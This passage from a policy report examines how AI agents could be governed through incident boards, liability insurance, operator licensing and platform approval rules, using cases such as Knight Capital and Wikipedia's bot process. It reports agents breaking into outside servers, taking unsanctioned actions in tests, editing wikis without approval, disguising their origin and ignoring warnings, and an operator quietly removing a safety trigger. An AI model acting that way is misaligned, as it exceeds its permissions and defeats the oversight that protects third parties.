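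Prosecutors and courts can also compel evidence, but they investigate whether somebody broke the law, and a company under suspicion has reason to admit as little as possible. American law partly separates safety investigations from litigation by barring the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use much of the factual material that NTSB investigators collect. A similar rule for AI might encourage engineers to speak frankly, but victims could reasonably object if they couldn't show a judge the most authoritative account of what happened to them.

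Critics could reply that plane crashes are a poor comparison. A crash is obvious, so investigators know about it at once. The Medicare break-in left no visible damage, and nobody outside OpenAI knew about it for 83 days. A board for AI incidents would therefore depend on the reporting duties that are now missing. It would also have to turn down most cases, because fully investigating each of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's complaint would overwhelm a small agency. Many of the people able to analyse such incidents work for the companies under investigation, which generally pay better than governments.

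The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. On the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, officials and industry experts examined major hacks. The board could not issue subpoenas, but in 2024 it published a severe report on Microsoft, concluding that Chinese hackers' theft of government emails had been preventable. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American phone companies. The Microsoft report suggests that a board can do useful work without formal powers when a company cooperates. But after the dismissals, legal protection for a board's independence seems at least as important as the power to issue subpoenas.

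A board seems worth creating to investigate a few serious cases a year, while embedded assessors handle the rest. Assessors would be better placed to spot trouble early, and the board could take over when an incident involved several organisations or a company refused to answer questions.

Investigating across borders would be the hardest part. When a plane crashes abroad, an international treaty generally puts the country where it crashed in charge of the investigation and lets the country where it was designed take part. Under a similar rule, Australia would have led an inquiry into the Medicare break-in with American help. No such treaty exists for AI agents, so an Australian board would need cooperation from OpenAI or the American authorities to get records held in California.

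## Can insurance make operators careful and pay victims?

An investigation can establish what an agent did, but somebody still has to pay for the damage. After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not agreed by early September. OpenAI could afford that sum, but a small company whose agent did comparable damage probably could not, so a victim who won in court might collect very little.

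Liability insurance pays victims even if the operator has no money. It can also encourage operators to be careful, since an insurer that pays for accidents has reason to charge careless customers more or turn them away. But an operator that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when pressure from insurers outweighs moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, although the company did not fund his research.

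### An operator with too little to lose

A person or company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this leaves victims unpaid and also gives the person or company less reason to be careful.

Suppose an operator's agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million of damage to strangers. A precaution costing $50,000 a year, such as isolating the agent from most of the internet, would cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected damage would fall from $100,000 a year to $20,000, so the precaution would save society $80,000 a year, $30,000 more than it costs.

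Now suppose the operator owns only $1 million. It cannot lose more than that, however large the court's award, so its own expected loss falls from $10,000 to $2,000. It would be spending $50,000 to save $8,000, and it skips the precaution. In general, an operator with assets A compares the cost of a precaution with

(p₀ − p₁) × min(L, A)

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without and with the precaution, and L is the size of the harm. In this example the precaution pays for itself only if the operator owns at least $6.25 million.

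These figures apply under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator owes nothing, so the precaution would save it the whole $10,000, which is still far less than $50,000.

A law requiring $10 million of cover could correct the problem, depending on what the insurer can see. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Who bears the yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
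|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Uninsured operator with $1 million | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Insured operator whose premium reflects the precaution | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Insured operator whose insurer cannot observe the precaution | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

If taking the $50,000 precaution lowers the premium by $80,000, an insured operator will take it. But the operator would not buy this cover voluntarily, because the premium and the precaution together cost $70,000, while staying uninsured and careless has an expected cost of $10,000. If insurance were required, some operators would give up their agents rather than pay, which is reasonable if an agent earns less than the harm it can be expected to do.

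If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the operator takes it. The operator then gains nothing by being careful, so the insurer expects it to skip the precaution and charges $100,000. Victims get their money, but the operator has even less reason to take care than without insurance.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, helps only slightly. An operator with $1 million cannot pay a deductible larger than that, so a deductible can at most restore the original $8,000 incentive. Inspection is more promising. The precaution is worth $30,000 more than it costs, so inspecting for it is worthwhile if the inspection costs less than $30,000 a year. Inspecting an agent might mean examining its permissions, testing its isolation and reading samples of its logs.

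Large developers can pay a $10 million claim, but they might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. Trout expects insurance to do the most good in catastrophes, especially when the victims are strangers to the company. A stranger whose server an agent has wrecked can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as a customer could.

### What insurers are removing from ordinary policies

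Until recently, most business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, which insurers call "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover (Rosanes 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Insurers have mostly not charged for this risk. Some industry figures consider warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI products (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). AIUC sells such products, so its estimate deserves some caution, but insurers are acting as if they believe it.

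In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI came into use in the United States. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for insurers, and they change commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that a business buys against claims by other people:

- **CG 40 47** is the broadest. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, as Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains.
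- **CG 40 48**, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for "Coverage B only", removes personal and advertising injury and leaves the rest of the policy alone.
- **CG 35 08**, also from the Insurance Services Office, removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as any machine-based system that has learned from data and can produce content or responses, such as text or code. An agent built on a language model almost certainly fits that definition. American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link. If an agent misread a maintenance schedule and a boiler later exploded, the insurer could probably refuse to pay even if a worn valve was also to blame.

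Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a defendant could therefore lose cover merely because the claimant's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

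Nobody yet knows how many businesses have lost cover. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and says state regulators approved over 80% of requests. But filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects insurers to adopt the exclusions soon but says nobody will know how widely until customers renew their policies.

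The ISO forms would have made little difference to Hugging Face. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, and their standard wording does not count electronic data as property. Losses from a break-in usually fall under cyber insurance, and two cyber policies could apply. The victim's own policy pays for its investigation, repairs and lost business, while the operator's policy pays claims that others bring against it. If the victim's insurer pays first, it can usually sue the operator to get its money back. The insurer, which has lawyers and investigators, therefore has a reason to find out whose agent was responsible.

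Insurers have written cyber policies with human attackers in mind. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) raises the question of whether an agent that starts from a legitimate instruction but chooses harmful steps by itself counts as an attacker, and whether its actions were authorised. An operator whose own agent deletes its database may have no claim, because nobody broke in. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording by August.

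Draft wording at QBE and Beazley would cap payouts for certain AI losses at about 10% of a policy's value, according to the trade publication Life Insurance International. Beazley said the amendments were unfinished and not in any active policy. QBE said its core policy still fully covers a conventional cyber incident caused by AI. Under such a cap, a $10 million policy held by the operator with $1 million would pay only $1 million for an AI loss, and the operator would again be judgment-proof against most of the harm.

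Chubb, a large insurer, says one AI event can trigger several kinds of cover at once, including cyber, crime, directors', technology, media and general liability. Each insurer may then argue that another should pay, so having more cover may not help the victim.

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders and others sue the people who run a company. Furmansky, of the insurance broker Aon, describes a shareholder lawsuit against a social media platform over AI-related changes to a search engine. Shareholders might similarly sue a board that had ignored warnings about its company's agents if the share price fell on news that an agent had broken into and damaged a server. Any money would go to the shareholders, not to the server's owner.

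Insurers are also seeking to exclude AI from directors' and officers' liability insurance. Directors who risked their own savings might ask more questions about agents, although some cautious people might refuse to join boards that need their caution. Insurance could not protect executives from prison, which Senator Murphy has suggested as a penalty under his bill on hacking by agents.

### Policies written for AI agents

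Specialist insurers have begun to sell the cover that other insurers are removing. Munich Re's aiSure, the oldest of these products, dates from 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system exceeds that rate. This arrangement is easy to apply to a tool that screens mortgage applications, but much harder to apply to an agent with an open-ended task, because nobody can list in advance what counts as an error.

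Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers each customer up to $25 million of cover for poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations. AIUC offers up to $50 million, and its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. According to Allen, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

Insurers differ in which businesses they cover. AXA XL extended its cyber policy in 2024 to companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not to those that use someone else's service. Testudo, which began selling policies in January 2026, planned to insure businesses that use other companies' AI, but not developers or firms that customise a model. An operator that builds an agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic could be ineligible for both.

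Testudo also promised customers that it would avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big I. This is convenient for buyers, but an insurer that does not look closely at its customers cannot reward the careful ones with lower premiums. The policy may therefore compensate victims without making operators more careful.

AIUC has taken the opposite approach. It launched publicly in July 2025, and one of its founders had been chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025). Customers must be certified under AIUC-1, the company's standard for agents, before they can buy insurance. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. For example, clause D002, in the reliability part, requires a company to have independent testers check its agent for false outputs at least every three months, according to *Why You Should Join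 The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an article recommending the firm to job-seekers. The accompanying policy covers false outputs, leaked data, intellectual property infringement, and failures when the agent uses its tools. The last is the most relevant to harm on other people's systems.

Quarterly tests are frequent for insurance, where many customers fill in one questionnaire a year, but an operator can still change its agent the day after a test. AIUC also has mixed incentives. It writes the standard and earns money when customers pass, but it has good reason to be strict if it pays when a certified agent causes losses. An established insurance carrier backs its policies, so AIUC's share of those losses depends on its agreement with that carrier.

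### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurers set premiums by studying past losses, and there are very few involving agents. Allen cites a UK AI Security Institute report that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), but an insurer can't apply a figure from safety tests to a shopping assistant. Past losses also vary too widely in size to help much. Air Canada paid about 812 Canadian dollars for its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

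New products also spread before insurers can study them. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read its user's email and run commands on the user's computer. It appeared in late January 2026, and by March more than 260,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Hobbyists can run it without contacting an insurer.

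Correlated losses are a deeper problem, because they undermine the basic method of insurance. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay out $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be near that figure and will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a $20 million reserve is fairly safe.

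Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and that a defect makes all their agents fail together. The insurer's average yearly payout is still $10 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. If that happened, an insurer with $20 million in reserve would go bankrupt and pay each victim about two cents on the dollar. The insurer might also miss the danger, because it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and a manager who looked only at past losses would probably cut the premium.

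Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Operators give their agents different tools and limits, so a flaw in one model would not harm every customer equally. But most products in the AI Agent Index depend on three families of models, so one flaw could still affect many of them. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives a smaller example in which one badly adjusted AI camera on a production line approves thousands of defective items, each of which can lead to a claim.

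Some possible losses are also too large for any insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses attacks with biological weapons, collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. The cover available is tiny compared with such losses. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That month, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it violated three and faced significant challenges on five. Allen lists the largest possible loss and insurers' lack of information as two of the three violated criteria, but his paper gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

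### Allen's case for government help

In a September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in America, though no one chose them for the task. Insurers covered earlier risks, such as fire and car accidents, on condition that customers took precautions, but most of the market is refusing to cover AI. Allen thinks many businesses will treat an uninsurable use of AI almost as if it were illegal.

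That claim is probably too strong, because American companies have adopted generative AI very widely, often without knowing whether their policies cover it. Insurance works like a permit only where a law, lender or customer demands proof of it, and few demand it for AI.

Allen also cites a chart of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight kinds of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded. The count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy that covers each risk. A product liability policy, for example, is not meant to cover discrimination in hiring.

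He proposes four measures:

1. **An incident database.** NIST would run a voluntary, anonymous collection of AI incidents, and Congress would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties.
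2. **A working group on exclusions.** Federal officials and state insurance regulators would recommend how broad exclusions should be and map what businesses can no longer insure. They would also set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar requirement for cyber risks from 2019.
3. **A federal backstop.** The government would share catastrophic losses, but only after insurers and the AI industry had paid large sums themselves.
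4. **Licensed verifiers.** Independent organisations would check AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers could tell careful customers from careless ones.

The incident database seems the most useful place to start, because every insurer needs the information and none can collect enough alone. Even Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who are sceptical of insurers as regulators, want mandatory collection of incident data. Allen says that most AI incidents can be shared without helping attackers. That is true of a wrongly approved invoice, but a report of a break-in could reveal a flaw that nobody has yet fixed. Anonymous reports would help insurers set prices, but they would not tell victims whose agent caused the damage.

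The proposal for verifiers needs more caution. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, funded Allen's paper. Connecticut has already passed a law to license up to five verifiers in a trial from July 2027, and courts will be able to treat a verification as evidence in a lawsuit. A bill in Ohio would go much further by having courts presume that a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm its verifier examined. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hid risks from it. Proof of ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so the bill would remove much of the liability that gives a company reason to be careful and to buy insurance.

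Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a state licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but a verifier could still lose a client by being strict. Letting the insurer choose the verifier would be a simple improvement, since the insurer pays if the verifier is wrong.

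Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, doubt that the market needs help. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and specialist cover will grow as cyber insurance did. The new products partly support this view, but their coverage limits are low, and operators who have little to lose will not buy insurance voluntarily.

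### Should cover be compulsory?

In 1927, Massachusetts became the first American state to require car insurance, and almost every other state eventually followed. Compulsory cover suits cars well. Accidents are frequent and mostly independent, so insurers can predict them, and the police can use a car's number plate to check whether its owner is insured. But states generally require far less cover than a serious injury can cost, so the requirement reduces the judgment-proof problem but doesn't solve it.

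A similar rule for agents could apply to operators whose agents spend money, run code or change data on other people's systems. Websites, instead of the police, would check for insurance, perhaps by asking for proof of it along with the agent's credential. A hobbyist who uses an agent to summarise news articles should not have to buy a policy. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, combined with strict liability for some harms.

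Insurance depends on liability law, because a liability policy pays only when its holder is legally liable. If a maintainer cannot recover the cost of cleaning up after an agent because the law treats it as purely financial loss, the operator's insurer owes nothing. Trout concludes that insurance works best as a regulator when the law assigns liability without requiring proof of fault.

A no-fault fund would compensate victims without a lawsuit. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes such schemes as a safety net that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. One of his examples is a reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. Few people would hire a lawyer over so small a loss, but a fund could refund thousands of them cheaply. But if every operator paid the same contribution, careful operators would subsidise careless ones.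 The fund could charge more to operators with a record of claims, if it could identify them.

For catastrophes, nuclear power is the usual comparison. Private insurers would not cover the full risk of American reactors in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor's owner now buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all reactors must contribute to a second layer, so each has a financial reason to care about safety at the others. The Act also limits the industry's total liability, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond the limit. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private layer, and no accident has yet drawn on the layers above it.

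*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a version for AI with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions, according to Allen. He sees a weakness in the comparison, because America has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, while tens of thousands of organisations run AI in millions of places. This is a good reason not to apply the nuclear model to operators, but a weaker objection to a scheme that covers only the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

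Trout favours a narrow requirement that major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would have reason to inspect one another because they would pay for one another's disasters. They would also have reason to fund safety research, whereas an ordinary insurer that funded it would also help competitors who paid nothing.

He would not let developers meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers only them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. A captive is a legitimate way to set money aside, but it doesn't make a developer any less judgment-proof if it holds no more than the developer could have paid anyway.

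Governments have also backed private terrorism insurance, through Britain's Pool Re from 1993 and the American Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The American programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks each year. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends similar exercises for AI. They would suit correlated losses, for which insurers have few past claims to study. For example, an insurer could estimate what it would owe if a popular model began deleting many users' files at once.

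A backstop can make developers reckless, because they have less reason to prevent the worst losses if they expect taxpayers to cover them. The AIUC-led report warns that the American terrorism programme works partly as a subsidy. Making the industry pay for losses before taxpayers do reduces this problem. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Merck, the drug company, for example, spent years arguing with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. They settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, only in January 2024.

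### Have insurers made other things safer?

LawAI, a legal research institute, describes cases in which insurers improved safety. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Property insurers later paid for safety standards for electrical goods. After the Second World War, car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. LawAI says they contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because roads, medicine and the law also improved.

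Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is worse. Allen reports that Schwarcz and Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed further attacks. According to another LawAI post, insurers' efforts did little to reduce their customers' overall exposure.

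*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues instead that long questionnaires and lower premiums for good safeguards have improved security at many companies. These measures may well have led some customers to install better protection. But a completed questionnaire shows only what a customer told its insurer, and according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers rarely checked the answers.

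Fire insurance differs from cyber insurance largely because fire risks are easier to observe. An inspector can see that a wall is brick, and it will still be brick next year, whereas a company's network changes every week and attackers look for weaknesses that the insurer's questionnaire missed. Agents are more like networks, and may themselves look for ways around safeguards. Allen believes that AI insurers can avoid the failures of cyber insurance if verifiers and shared incident data are in place from the start. That is plausible, but insurers must also be willing to lose business. A careless operator can buy from whichever insurer asks the fewest questions, unless the law sets minimum checks that every insurer must make.

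## Should operators need a licence?

An operator that one insurer turns away can look for a less demanding one. It could not avoid a licensing law this way, because it would need an authority's approval before running its agents. A licence is permission that a person or company must obtain in advance and that the authority can later withdraw. Licensing is stricter than registration, because a registrar normally accepts anyone who supplies the required details.

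An authority could license the operator of an agent, much as it licenses a driver, after examining the operator's staff, procedures and finances. It could instead license each agent, much as it approves a model of car, but it would have to repeat the examination whenever the operator changed the model or the tools, which can happen several times a day. A platform can also grant permission that applies only on its own site. Stock-market regulators already license the firms behind autonomous software, and some platforms approve individual automated accounts, so there is evidence on how both approaches work.

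### The market access rule

Trading programs decide when to buy or sell shares and send the orders themselves, far faster than a person could check them. In the United States, they can reach a stock exchange only through a broker registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Before 2010, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, a practice known as naked access. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) explains that the SEC had grown concerned that some brokers were not controlling the risks.

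In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with access to an exchange must have controls that:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a financial limit set in advance
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
- admit only people and accounts that the broker has approved
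- send the broker's surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot substitute its own. The only exception is that the broker can delegate some legal checks to another registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

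Under this rule, the SEC holds brokers responsible for the orders sent under their names, whoever wrote the software, rather than approving individual trading programs.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest American brokers and handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty software update nearly destroyed the firm.

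In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

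When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, which kept sending smaller orders for each one without registering that it was complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades involving 397 million shares, and eventually lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

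Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally did not read such messages. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the fault while orders kept going out, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to malfunction too.

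The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm, and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was a registered broker, and the rule had applied to it for over a year, so neither registration nor the rule prevented the accident. In March 2012, its chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that it complied. The regime worked much better after the accident. The SEC knew whose orders they were, could examine the firm's records and staff, and completed the case in less than 15 months. It had to show only that the firm's controls were not reasonably designed, whereas a prosecutor under hacking law might have to prove that someone at Knight intended or foresaw the flood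 of orders.

The SEC also criticised Knight for its narrow response to an earlier error. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether other systems might send out erroneous orders. OpenAI responded similarly when it closed the flaw in its package server and resumed its hacking tests. A regulator with powers like the SEC's could have penalised OpenAI for having inadequate rules on when to stop a test, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

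### Europe's testing and shutdown duties

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, regulates algorithmic trading under the heading *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its own national regulator and the regulator of the market where it trades. Its national regulator can ask at any time about the firm's strategies, limits and tests. Firms that trade at high frequency must keep chronological records of every order, including those they cancel. Brokers may not give customers direct access to a market without adequate controls.

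A technical standard sets out the details. A firm must employ enough people who understand its programs, and must test those programs in an environment separate from the live market. A designated person must authorise each new program or substantial update. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor each program's trading in real time. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

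The standard requires a "kill functionality", which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every market. To support this, the firm must be able to tell which program and which trader or client was responsible for each order. The system must also switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm remains fully responsible for these duties when it uses software bought from a supplier.

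The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance in February on how national regulators should supervise algorithmic trading, including trading that uses AI. The guidance is not binding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors want.

Some of these safeguards would be harder to apply to general-purpose agents. A computer can check the price and quantity of every share order against a limit, and traders can cancel outstanding orders. If an agent sends the police a false tip, there is no comparable number to check, and the operator cannot recall the tip once an officer has read it.

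### Wikipedia's approval process

Wikipedia's volunteers license bots task by task. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, in its 2024 version, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. **Request.** The operator publicly describes what the bot will do and how fast, and shows that other editors want the task done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work.
2. **Trial.** A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator must check the bot's edits and repair any mistakes.
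3. **Marked account.** An approved bot gets a "bot" flag. It must have its own account, with a name that shows it is automated and a page that identifies the operator's account.
4. **Supervision.** The operator must answer other editors' questions and repair any damage. A completely new task usually needs a new approval, and without special permission a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute.
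5. **Blocking.** Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or does something outside it. The community can also re-examine an approval, and operators can appeal against a refusal.

The named operator can be a pseudonym, because Wikipedia does not require editors to reveal their real names. A pseudonym is usually enough on Wikipedia, where the community can question and block an account. It would be little help to someone who wanted to sue the operator.

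The process suits bots that do one predictable job. The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections. AI agents are built largely to do work that depends on context, so few could win approval under the rules as written.

Approval also works only if editors notice the bots that never applied. Greig reported that OpenAI's agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without the required disclosure and approval. Wikimedia did not announce this until October. Editors were faster to notice TomWikiAssist, the agent whose operator later called its ban an overreaction. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account began writing articles in the first week of March 2026, and volunteers flagged them on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI and wrote on its user page that it took responsibility for checking its content.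 Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I'm Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* quotes a later blog post in which the agent conceded that it "hadn't filed for approval" and that the block was fair.

One editor tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, the model it ran on. This worked at first, but the same string had no effect some days later. A later check of the agent's public code suggested that its operator had changed it in the meantime. The block on the agent's account still worked because Wikipedia controlled it. A shutdown mechanism required by law would give other people little protection if operators could quietly remove it.

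TomWikiAssist edited at about the pace of a person, and editors disagreed about whether rules designed for fast, high-volume bots covered it. Less than two weeks later, editors reported another suspected agent, which used home internet connections to disguise its origin and ignored their warnings. Wikipedia's editors have since tightened their rules on AI-written text. In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, warns that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

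### Games and chat rooms

The online game World of Warcraft bans automated play. A program that hunts for treasure all night gives its owner an unfair advantage and floods the game's economy with goods. The game's publisher, Blizzard, uses software to detect such programs and closes the accounts of players who use them. A company called MDY sold one, Glider, and redesigned it to escape detection. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Glider's users had broken their contract with Blizzard but had not infringed its copyright. The court also found MDY liable under a law against tools that get around access controls, so Blizzard could act against the toolmaker as well as the players.

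Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source programmers, requires explicit permission from a named moderator before anyone brings an AI bot into a chat room, according to the rules in its *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (2026). Announcing that the bot is there is not enough. Staff must also assume that the bot may take any action its software allows, whatever its instructions are. This is a sensible way to assess agents, since telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was real did not restrain it.

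Unapproved agents kept arriving on Libera.Chat despite the network's policy. Several people who ran them emailed the staff and appeared to believe that the policy did not apply to their software, according to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). The network can bar the agents it detects, but it has no authority over the people who run them.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep out a shopping agent that its customers want to use. The agent is built into Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the agent entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter in late 2025 demanding that it stop, tried to block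 the agent technically, and then sued under the federal anti-hacking law (the CFAA) and its Californian counterpart.

On 9 March 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court considered Amazon likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit suspended the order (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026), and it cancelled the order on 4 August.

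The appeal depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. Comet is a browser that runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon with a tool and that Perplexity was not accessing it. It added that the CFAA concerns access by a person, however advanced the tool. The CFAA is also a criminal law, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

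The judges stressed they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Amazon could win with another kind of claim. Wilson Sonsini mentions contract law, interference with property and the law on access controls that Blizzard used. An operator might also have a weaker defence if its agent connects to a shop directly from the operator's servers. OpenAI, for example, could not easily rely on the ruling to defend itself over Hugging Face, because its agents ran on its own systems and no outside customer was directing them.

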